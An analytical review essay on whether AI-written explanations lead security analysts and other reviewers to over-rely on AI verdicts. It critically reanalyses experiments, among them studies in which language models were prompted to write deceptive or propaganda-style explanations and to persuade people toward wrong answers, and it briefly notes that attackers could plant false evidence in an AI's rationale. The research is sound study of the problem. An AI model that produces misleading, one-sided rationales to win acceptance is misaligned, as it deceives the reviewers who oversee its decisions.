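Analysts may also give less weight to cautiously worded reports. In the university SOC, they removed the recommendation from 60% of the companion's "uncertain" findings, compared with 33% of its "malicious" ones. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that people in a simulated SOC were more likely to accept assertive recommendations than hedged ones. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or any statistics for this result, so the result is weak evidence.

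A few of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed admitted that they did not always verify AI output. The researchers acknowledge that people may exaggerate how carefully they check, so the true number could be higher. The interviews can't provide an error rate, since nobody observed the participants making decisions.

In a survey by ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity, 89% of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*. This suggests that mistakes get through in most organisations, but one bad recommendation among thousands would be enough for a respondent to say yes.

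Logs of what analysts ask AI are better evidence of behaviour, and they look more reassuring. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly used the model to understand technical data and build context, and did not use it to make high-stakes decisions. CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved in the study, concludes that they preferred evidence and context that helped them make their own decisions.

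But those analysts chose what to ask. An analyst who asks what a command does gets an explanation of the command, without a verdict on the alert. The university's companion included a verdict in every draft, as do the automated triage agents that companies now sell. Analysts who never ask a chatbot for a verdict could still defer to one that they are given automatically.

### The work of reading explanations

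Checking an AI's explanation takes effort, which could cancel out some of the time the AI saves. Singh and Mulgund (2025) call this effort "explanation load" in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*. They interviewed twelve practitioners and found that attention had moved from raw alerts to the AI's confidence scores, reasons and evidence trails. A later University at Buffalo account of Singh's research, *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, which AI wrote and a staff member edited, reports 32 interviews.

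The ISC2 survey supports this, with 65% of respondents saying they spend more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations. By contrast, Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three main users in the university SOC saved 30–50% of their time per ticket, based on the users' own estimates and the recorded times. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15 minutes by hand.

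The companion wrote its reports in the SOC's usual format, so they may have been unusually quick to check. Analysts could also have saved some of the time by checking less. One analyst said the companion freed time for deeper analysis, but the study did not measure how analysts spent the time they saved.

The practitioners interviewed at Buffalo also cared about being able to defend a decision to auditors, regulators or lawyers. When they disagreed with the AI, their organisations used second opinions, dual approvals and formal documentation of the override. These rules are meant to keep people accountable, but they could also discourage them from correcting the AI. An analyst who accepts the AI's verdict already has a written justification, while one who rejects it has to write a new one and perhaps persuade a colleague.

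In the university SOC, by contrast, analysts could reject a recommendation by deleting a few sentences, and they did so on almost a third of tickets. The interviews do not show how much the stricter rules affect decisions, but organisations that want analysts to challenge AI verdicts should be wary of making it much more work to disagree than to agree.

*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effects of explanations on 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge, who used an AI system to help them decide which malicious internet domains to block. People who received explanations did not find the task more demanding than those who received none, which is some evidence against explanation load, at least for a simple task. They did not perform better either.

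The participants reported trusting the AI less after using it with explanations. Their comments suggest that they had their own criteria for judging domains, and that seeing the AI's criteria made them doubt it. Fluent explanations therefore don't always make experts trust an AI more. But lower trust did not lead to better decisions, much as doubting the aid did not protect the students in the flight simulator.

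## A field experiment that compared bare verdicts with written rationales

In the phishing trial and the university SOC, everyone who saw the AI's verdict could also read its rationale, so neither study shows how much the rationale mattered. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues compared bare verdicts with verdicts accompanied by rationales in an experiment on screening proposals for health innovations. The rationales barely changed how often people agreed with the AI overall, but they made people more likely to accept one kind of rejection. One of the researchers has since reported that people with rationales accepted far more of the AI's mistaken rejections.

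### Three ways to screen 48 applications

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for ventures that address social problems. Its staff reject about half the applications before outside judges score the rest. The researchers randomly chose 48 of the 531 applications to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge and had 228 people screen them.

Seventy-two of the 228 participants were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, whom the researchers counted as experts. The other 156 were mainly students, including 113 business undergraduates who took part for course credit. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) calls all 228 "experienced evaluators", but that description fits fewer than a third of them.

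An application had to meet five criteria to pass. The three that MIT Solve's screeners regarded as objective were whether the venture had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge question and used technology. The two they regarded as matters of opinion were whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to send to an outside reviewer.

GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now far behind the best, judged every application on each criterion and wrote about 200 words to justify each judgment. It recommended passing 20 applications and rejecting 28. The evaluators worked under three conditions:

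- **No AI:** they saw the application and the criteria.
- **Verdict only:** they also saw whether the AI had passed or failed the application on each criterion.
- **Verdict with rationale:** they saw the same verdicts and the AI's written justifications.

Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, and screened 5 to 15 applications in each. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application. About 21 people judged each application under each condition, for a total of 3,002 decisions.

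The researchers generated the AI's output in advance, so everyone who saw a verdict on a given application saw the same one. The two AI conditions differed only in whether the verdict came with a written rationale, so if people accepted verdicts more often with a rationale, the rationale caused the increase.

The design predates language models that can write fluent rationales. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used the same three conditions with a simulated AI that recognised food in pictures, and separately measured how well people performed when its explanations were wrong.

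People in the verdict-only condition knew which criteria an application had failed, so they had some idea of the AI's reasons. The experiment therefore measures what prose adds to a structured verdict, which is probably less than it would add to a plain yes or no. Everyone, including people in the no-AI condition, could also open an AI-written summary of the application. This could affect comparisons with the no-AI condition, but not the comparison between the two AI conditions.

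### Which decisions the rationales changed

The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched the AI's. The figures for the two kinds of rejection come from the paper's regression estimates.

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
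| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), seeing the AI's verdict raised agreement with it by 19 percentage points. Adding the rationale raised agreement by another 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. According to the abstract, people with AI were 19% more likely to align with it. The verdict alone accounts for nearly all of that increase, but a reader could easily attribute it to the explanations because the figure comes right after a statement that explanations increase reliance.

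*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone about the 2026 version of the paper, gives similar agreement rates of 54% without AI and roughly 75% in both AI conditions. It also claims that evaluators accepted the AI's recommendations 67% of the time. In the first version of the paper, 67% is the average across all three conditions, including the one where evaluators received no AI recommendations.

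The rationale made a clear difference only when the AI rejected an application on a subjective criterion, where it raised agreement by about 12 points (p = 0.006). That result would remain significant after correcting for testing three kinds of recommendation.

The researchers also conclude that rationales made evaluators stricter overall, since evaluators passed 57% of applications when shown rationales and 62% when shown bare verdicts. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the test they cite shows only that the three conditions did not all have the same pass rate. That could be true even if the pass rates in the two AI conditions were identical. The 5-point difference is about 2.3 standard errors if the decisions are treated as independent, which may not hold because each evaluator made many of them.

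Rationales may have mattered only for subjective rejections because agreement with those had more room to rise. Most people already agreed with the AI's passes and objective rejections after seeing the bare verdict, whereas fewer than half accepted its subjective rejections. Another possible explanation is that evaluators can check an objective claim. If the AI fails a venture for having no prototype, the application will often show whether it has one. Evaluators can't look up whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time, so a well-written argument may carry more weight.

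According to Okoone, the researchers attribute this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. A rejection also feels safer, because it commits nobody to anything. This may be partly right, but it does not explain why rationales failed to increase agreement with objective rejections, which are just as negative.

The rationales had a similar effect on rejections by MIT Solve's experts and by the students, although a sample with 72 experts could be too small to reveal a moderate difference. In the mammogram experiments, experience helped readers dismiss false alarms about things they could see in the image. Experience may help less when the judgment is largely a matter of taste.

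### When the AI rejected good applications

More agreement with the AI is harmful only when the AI is wrong. The researchers had experts (four, according to Okoone) assess all the applications to find out when it was.

In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, describes how evaluators handled applications that the AI had rejected but experts had rated highly. Evaluators who saw only the verdict overruled these rejections 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw the rationale.

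Acceptance of these wrong verdicts rose from 20% to 60%. The rationale caused this 40-point increase, because nothing else differed between the two conditions. Ayoubi does not give the rate at which people without AI rejected the same applications, so we can't work out how much of the 60% is over-reliance in the strict sense.

The effect probably comes from very few applications. Across all 28 rejections, evaluators overruled the AI about 40% of the time with a bare verdict and 35% with a rationale. The gap was 40 points on the wrong rejections but only 5 points overall, so wrong rejections were rare or rationales made evaluators overrule more of the correct ones. If rationales had no effect on the correct ones, about an eighth of the rejections were wrong, or three or four applications.

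On that assumption, evaluators accepted about 66% of the correct rejections in both AI conditions, and discrimination (d') between correct and wrong rejections would fall from about 1.2 with bare verdicts to nearly zero with rationales. The exact values are unreliable because the calculation combines rounded figures from two accounts of the experiment, but a large fall is very likely if both sets of figures are right. In the phishing trial, by contrast, discrimination changed little.

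Twenty-one people judged each application in each condition, so even three or four applications yield 60 to 80 decisions per condition, and chance differences between evaluators are unlikely to explain the gap. It is less certain that other rationales would have been as persuasive. Each application had only one set, so a few unusually convincing paragraphs from GPT-4 could have produced much of the effect.

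The researchers' conclusion about overall quality has changed from version to version, although the number of evaluators and applications has stayed the same.

| Version | Did AI improve the quality of decisions? |
|---|---|
| *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the first version | Bare verdicts beat both no AI and verdicts with rationales |
| The 2025 conference paper | Both AI conditions beat no AI, and rationales added nothing |
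| The abstract for a talk in November 2026 | Bare verdicts improved decisions, and rationales did not |

These conclusions can't all be true for the same measure of quality, so the ranking probably depends on how the researchers scored the decisions. According to all of them, rationales never led to better decisions than bare verdicts.

The last version, on *TECHNIS's Current Seminar* page, attributes the failure of the rationales to "asymmetric compliance", meaning that evaluators followed rejections disproportionately and so turned down more good applications. Okoone adds that evaluators also let through fewer weak ones. An organisation mainly worried about wasting its judges' time might accept that trade-off.

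### From an advantage to a paradox

The first version was fairly hopeful about AI. The researchers suggested that a language model could filter out applications that failed objective criteria before people saw them. They also proposed using it as a "sounding board" for subjective judgments. They thought evaluators could develop "AI interaction expertise", a skill in questioning AI output that is separate from subject knowledge. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarised the paper as an account of how AI can augment decisions about early-stage innovations.

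By 2025 the researchers were writing about a "human-AI oversight paradox", in which explanations meant to strengthen people's judgment make them rely on the AI more. The 2026 abstract uses the original title again but makes the stronger claim that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

The main contrast also changed, from objective versus subjective criteria in the first version to passes versus rejections in the later ones. The agreement rates fit the earlier contrast better, because in this experiment the rationales made people more likely to follow rejections on subjective criteria but not on objective ones. It is therefore too broad to say that people follow explained rejections.

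### Whether evaluators stopped checking

The researchers think that busy evaluators rely on the rationale instead of their own judgment. In the abstract of their 2025 working paper, reproduced by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), they say this happens "under the high cognitive load of rapid innovation screening". They call the process "selective cognitive substitution" in the conference paper. In the 2026 version, they write that persuasive text replaces independent verification and that fluent explanations give people an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding a decision better than they do.

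The researchers found the effect under cognitive load, but the experiment does not test whether the load contributed to it, because every condition had the same timer. With ten minutes per application, the rationales might have misled people less, or just as much.

Time pressure may be a simpler explanation. Reading a 200-word rationale takes most of a minute, and GPT-4 wrote one for each of the five criteria. A reviewer with two and a half minutes who reads even two of them has much less time for the application, and might miss its strengths without finding the rationales especially persuasive. The result would be the same, but the remedy would be different, since shorter rationales or more time could help.

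The first version relies on mouse clicks, which the researchers recorded in three of the four sessions, as evidence of what evaluators did. If rationales replaced checking, we would expect evaluators who had them to check less. But the number of clicks differed only marginally between conditions (p = 0.090), and decision times did not differ, which is unsurprising because evaluators had a timer.

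The link between clicks and decisions doesn't fit the theory neatly. When the AI rejected an application on an objective criterion and gave its rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule the AI, relative to the pattern without AI. The researchers take this as a sign of scrutiny. That seems reasonable, although people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked to find support for their view.

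For subjective rejections, people who saw only the verdict were more likely to agree with the AI if they clicked more, again relative to the pattern without AI. The researchers suggest that these people were looking for the reason behind the rejection, whereas people with a rationale already had one and saw no need to look. That may be right, but since more checking went with more agreement in the verdict-only condition, the clicks are not evidence that checking led people to overrule wrong rejections.

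A count of clicks also doesn't show which passages a person read. Wright summarizes the research as showing that people stop checking, but these data don't support a claim that strong. It is clearer from the data that rationales changed decisions than how they did so.

In the 2025 conference paper, evaluators aligned with the AI more when its rationales were more persuasive and more consistent across the criteria. This fits the idea that people use a coherent story as a shortcut. But the AI may also have written more coherent rationales when its verdict was better supported, and then following them would be sensible. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how persuasive the rationale is while keeping the case the same.

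### Expert opinion, strict thresholds and proposals without an attacker

A "wrong" rejection in this experiment is one that a few experts disagreed with. Whether a health venture deserves to advance is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether an email is malicious. Experts may also rate a proposal highly because the idea is good, even though it breaks a screening rule. An evaluator who rejected a good idea because it had no prototype would be applying the rules correctly.

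Some of the AI's disagreements with people came from the passing threshold the researchers chose. GPT-4 gave each application a confidence score on every criterion, and the application needed at least 75% to pass. The researchers chose this threshold, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. People working without AI passed 68% of applications, while the AI passed 42%. A lower threshold would have turned some of the disputed rejections into passes. The experiment therefore partly measures whether a rationale can persuade people to apply a stricter standard, rather than to accept a factual mistake.

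These objections mainly concern whether the written rationales made decisions worse. The effect on acceptance remains, because evaluators judged the same applications and saw the same verdicts, yet handled the subjective rejections differently when rationales were included.

The evaluators also had little at stake. Staff, judges and some of the students received $15 to $20, depending on their group and session length, and the undergraduates received course credit. Bono's analysts, by contrast, earned more for being right. People with more at stake might read a rationale more critically.

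It is hard to guess how a newer model would change the results. It would probably write better arguments for its mistakes, but it would also make fewer mistakes. Those that remain might be on cases people have trouble judging for themselves.

Security work also involves an adversary. Applicants want to look good, but they generally want the screener to understand their proposals, whereas an attacker tries to make harmful activity look ordinary and can leave false evidence for an AI to include in its rationale. Attacks are also extremely rare among alerts, while the AI in the experiment passed and rejected applications in roughly similar numbers. On the other hand, a security verdict often rests on facts that an analyst can check, and rationales had no measurable effect in the experiment when the criteria were objective.

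It's unclear whether a rejection is more like a security flag or a clearance. It finds fault, as a flag does, but a rejected application gets no further review, like a cleared alert. Analysts should worry most about explained flags if rationales are persuasive because they find fault, but about explained clearances if rationales are persuasive because they give a tired reviewer permission to be finished with an item. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because every rejection both found fault and ended the review.

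## Experiments that vary how persuasive the explanation is

Each application in the MIT Solve experiment had only one set of rationales, so the experiment could not test whether more persuasive ones would have swayed people further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model explain its predictions in different styles. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but a more persuasive style did not make them follow it more.

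### One prediction, four presentations

Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online and assigned each person one of two prediction tasks. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, using a table of facts such as study time, absences and earlier failures. The other half predicted whether someone in the United States earned more than about $108,000 a year, using facts such as occupation, education and working hours. Each person judged 20 cases and saw GPT-4o's prediction for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right about 68% of the time on students and 74% on incomes.

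A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation in one of three styles.

| Condition | What the prompt asked for | How often people followed the AI, compared with the prediction alone | Share of people who were more accurate than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | No explanation | n/a | 30.0% |
| Neutral | An explanation | More often (p = 0.03) | 31.2% |
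| Mildly persuasive | A brief explanation in "a persuasive style" | Perhaps more often (p just under 0.09) | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive | A brief explanation in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" | No significant difference | 23.8% |

The styles were easy to tell apart. In one example, the neutral explanation listed "several positive indicators" in a student's record, while the extreme one described the same student as "destined to pass" and any doubt as "a baseless attack". The explanations were roughly similar in length. Each appeared word by word, and people could not answer until the text was complete, so they were probably more likely to read it than Bono's analysts, who had to open a separate file.

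Contrary to the researchers' prediction, more persuasive explanations did not make people follow the AI more or lower their accuracy. The four groups did differ in how often they followed the AI (p = 0.03), but the clearest rise came with the neutral explanation. Neither accuracy (p = 0.44) nor the share of people who beat the AI differed significantly between the groups.

In an exploratory analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose about as much as acceptance of correct ones, and in some cases more. This may explain why people followed a mostly correct AI more often without becoming more accurate. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 5 points and the AI is right 70% of the time, people gain 3.5 points of accuracy on the correct predictions and lose 1.5 on the wrong ones, for a net gain of 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per group would probably miss a difference that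 small, so the explanations may have slightly helped or slightly hurt accuracy.

Marusich and colleagues describe this pattern as reduced discernment. But if acceptance of correct and wrong predictions rose equally, the explanations mostly made people more willing to accept any prediction (a lower criterion, c). People's ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones (d') would clearly have fallen only if acceptance of wrong predictions had risen considerably more. The researchers do not report testing whether the two increases differed.

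The extreme explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. Response times varied widely, and the extra time did not measurably improve accuracy.

### Fluent prose and rhetorical force

The experiment separates two effects that are often lumped together as "persuasive AI". Comparing the bare prediction with the neutral explanation shows the effect of adding a fluent explanation, and comparing the neutral explanation with the persuasive ones shows the effect of rhetorical force. Only adding a fluent explanation had a clear effect, which suggests that a SOC is unlikely to solve the problem by telling its AI to write in a neutral tone.

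The "neutral" explanations were neutral only in tone and still made a one-sided case for the prediction. In one example, GPT-4o predicted a high income for a manager who worked only 28 hours a week. The short hours counted against the prediction, but the neutral explanation mentioned them only to argue that bonuses and stock options could make up for them. A triage agent that writes its rationale after reaching a verdict could easily do the same.

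The explanations also added almost no evidence, because the table already showed the facts about each person and the model contributed only general knowledge, such as that managers tend to be well paid. The extra reliance therefore came mostly from how the model selected and interpreted facts people could already see. A security rationale, by contrast, often reports lookups the analyst has not seen, which gives the analyst a better reason to rely on it but also more to check.

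The result for the extreme explanations is harder to interpret. The researchers asked for propaganda and logical fallacies, and the resulting language was exaggerated. One explanation opened with "Ladies and gentlemen" and compared a college degree to a sword. Readers may have recognised a sales pitch and discounted it, which could have cancelled out any effect of the more forceful language. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary persuasiveness alone. Software rated the extreme texts as more persuasive, but people may not have found them so.

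The mildly persuasive explanations are therefore a better test, because they left out the worst exaggerations. They also did not make people follow the AI more than the neutral explanations did, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, approached the question from the other direction by removing rhetoric instead of adding it. They had an AI talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed, which lowered their belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points. When they told it to persuade without using facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8. The content of the argument evidently did most of the work. (The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so rhetoric may still have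 made a small contribution.)

Evidence is mixed on whether people discount persuasion when they recognise it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that people were harder to sway on political questions after a short warning that AI can be prompted to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a card disclosing the chatbot's intent and exact instructions reduced estimated persuasion on all 60 policy issues, while a simple label did little. But Costello and colleagues found no detectable change when they told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Marusich's participants could plausibly have discounted the propaganda, but nothing in the experiment confirms it.

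### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that people could not easily check against facts in front of them. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. One group saw only the labels, and the other also saw explanations.

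The explanations came from GPT-3, which is far weaker than any model a company would use for this today. For each headline, the researchers had it complete the sentences "This is true because…" and "This is false because…", which produced one honest and one deceptive explanation. They then selected the most relevant explanations. The table shows the average ratings implied by the paper's regression.

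| Headline and label | Label only | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, correctly labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, wrongly labelled true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, correctly labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, wrongly labelled false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong labels alone caused most of the shift in belief. Compared with correct labels, they raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 1.72, but that is an interaction term in the regression, not the whole effect.) Adding deceptive explanations moved beliefs another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. People who saw only wrong labels still rated true headlines slightly above false ones, while those who also saw deceptive explanations found the false headlines more believable.

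Honest explanations helped, but their effect was smaller, at 0.07 points on false headlines and 0.15 on true ones. Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. A simpler possibility is that many people already leaned towards the right answer, so an honest explanation had less room to change their rating.

Other experiments support the simpler explanation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) chose people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory, so their beliefs could move either way. An AI could substantially raise or lower their belief, and neither truth nor falsehood had a consistent advantage. That is still worrying if we hope reviewers will find bad arguments less convincing. More encouragingly, telling the AI to use only accurate information made it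 much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy theories.

In the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its claims, if true, would establish that the label was correct. For false headlines, deceptive explanations convinced people less when their logic was invalid. For true headlines wrongly labelled false, invalid logic made no detectable difference. Readers can sometimes spot a gap in an argument without knowing the subject, but they need outside evidence to catch a false premise in a valid argument. For example, an analyst who reads "the sender's domain belongs to our payroll provider, so the email is genuine" has to look up who owns the domain.

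Trust in AI made people more likely to follow a wrong label, but it did not increase the additional effect of a deceptive explanation. The explanations may therefore have persuaded people through their content, not just because people deferred to a machine.

In a second set of data, where another 610 people judged trivia statements under the same conditions, deceptive explanations also did not have a significantly greater effect than wrong labels alone. The paper's abstract does not mention this result. Labels without explanations had a larger effect on trivia than on headlines, perhaps because people who have no idea of the answer accept the label, which leaves little for an explanation to add.

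### Changing an opinion and accepting a verdict

Marusich's small effects look surprising given the 2026 research on AI persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. AI shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. It also raised donations to a children's charity by 21% of a £1 bonus, compared with 7% for professional canvassers.

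These results are poor estimates of how often an analyst would accept a wrong clearance. An alert has a correct answer, unlike a policy opinion or a decision about how much to give to charity. People in the policy experiments also spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation with an AI meant to change their views, whereas an analyst may spend seconds on a rationale. Most importantly, an analyst can check the logs to find out whether the AI is right. A shift of a few points on an opinion scale also can't be converted into an acceptance rate, because that rate depends on how many people were close to changing their answer.

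The way the AI persuaded people may carry over to alert review better than the size of its effect. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Emphatic language did not explain its advantage. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

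This could explain why propaganda added so little in Marusich's experiment, since it changed the tone without adding facts. It also suggests that reviewers could agree more often with a rationale listing fifteen checks than with one listing three, even if the extra checks were irrelevant. But length can't be the only factor, because halving the AI's messages in *Just the Facts* did not make them detectably less persuasive.

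Other evidence suggests that AI persuasion is weaker outside experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, these participants' opinions had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of AI persuasion, because chatbots can't make people sit through such conversations.

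That reassurance doesn't extend to alert review, where reading the AI's case is part of the job. For every alert, the analyst reads an argument about the exact question they have to decide, just before deciding it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted people again, typically ten months later, but a wrong rationale can cause an error even if the analyst believes it only until they close the ticket.

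*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring acceptance of a verdict, because its questions about physics, probability and logic had right answers. In one experiment, 420 students answered such questions and then received advice from an AI on some of them. The last advice was always wrong and concerned a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Of the students who saw only a message stating that the other answer was correct, 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who discussed the question with the AI.

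Every student who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. The 25-point gap shows that arguments can greatly increase over-reliance, even when people start out nearly certain. But the AI had instructions to persuade, the students could not look anything up, and a conversation lets an AI respond to each objection. A written rationale would probably have a smaller effect, though perhaps not much smaller. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

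The students' experience with the AI mattered only if they learned the correct answers. Before the final question, some had discussed four questions on which the AI was always wrong. Among those who learned this after each question, 21% accepted its wrong answer to the final question, compared with 48% of those who received no feedback. Among students whose AI had always been right before the final question, 38% accepted the wrong answer, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Like the students without feedback, an analyst who accepts a wrong clearance usually doesn't find out. Marusich's participants learned after every case whether they had been right, so they may have been warier than analysts would be.

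AI advice can also mislead people who have everything they need to work out the answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when people knew it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. These figures combine the effects of the recommendation and the argument for it, so they don't show how much the argument added.

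### Why an explanation can feel like understanding

Danry and colleagues review some of psychologists' accounts of why people accept explanations too readily. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial or meaningless one. People also tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly, which is known as the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease, called fluency, for a sign of truth. Clear, well-organised prose could have a similar effect the first time someone reads it.

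The illusion of explanatory depth, which the MIT Solve researchers used to explain their results, could also play a part. An analyst who can follow every sentence of a rationale may mistake understanding the AI's account of the alert for understanding the alert itself.

None of these experiments tests fluency directly. Marusich's neutral explanation combined smooth prose with an interpretation of the facts, and either could have made people follow the AI more. Danry's explanations also added new claims. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to present the same reasons in polished and clumsy prose and keep everything else constant.

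The evidence on false understanding is also indirect. If explanations gave people a false sense of understanding, their confidence might become a worse guide to whether they were right, but Marusich and colleagues found no sign of this. In Danry's experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. The researchers suggest that overconfidence might explain this. However, people rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation that misled them may also have made them feel well informed.

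## Experiments with two-sided explanations, sources and first judgments

Most of the rationales in these experiments argued only for the AI's verdict. Researchers have tried several ways to help people catch its mistakes, such as adding the case against the verdict, linking to sources, or hiding the verdict until people have made their own judgment. Any of these could reduce acceptance of wrong verdicts by making people more suspicious of all verdicts (a higher criterion, c), without making them better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones (a higher d'). Most of them also take reviewers' time.

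### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared five ways of presenting an AI's answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow an explanation but could not solve the problems themselves. For each problem, participants judged whether an answer from the AI model DeepSeek R1 was correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

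Five groups of 25 participants each saw a different format. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes out before it answers, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, which a second model had written afterwards. The fifth read reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be wrong.

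The paper gives the acceptance rates in this table, and d' and c follow from them.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
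| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

The acceptance rates don't support the abstract's claim that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People did this about as well with the reasoning trace, and they were equally accurate with both formats (60.4%). The summary also made people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the paper claims that only the two-sided format had both effects.

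The two formats differ mainly in their effect on people's criterion, which is how readily they accept an answer, whether right or wrong. The trace made people readier to accept any answer, while the two-sided explanation left them about as ready as they were with the answer alone. If an AI gave 1,000 answers and 900 were right, then at these rates people with two-sided explanations would catch about 7 more of the 100 errors than people with traces, but they would also reject about 66 more right answers. The two-sided explanation is therefore better than the trace only if accepting an error is more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

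Even these comparisons are uncertain, because each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgments and has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap in d' between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. In the paper's regression, people were significantly more accurate with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone (p = 0.032). But the raw difference in accuracy is 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +17. The regression's margin of error is too small for this number of judgments, so its p-value is probably too low.

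The evidence that explanations did harm is no stronger. Palod and colleagues say that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided explanation and 41.9% for the trace. The share of wrong answers that were accepted was highest with one-sided explanations, but only 4 points higher than with the answer alone.

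People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, the two-sided explanation 72% and the trace 57%, although discrimination was, if anything, lowest with the one-sided explanation. A company that chose the format its analysts liked best could easily pick the most persuasive one.

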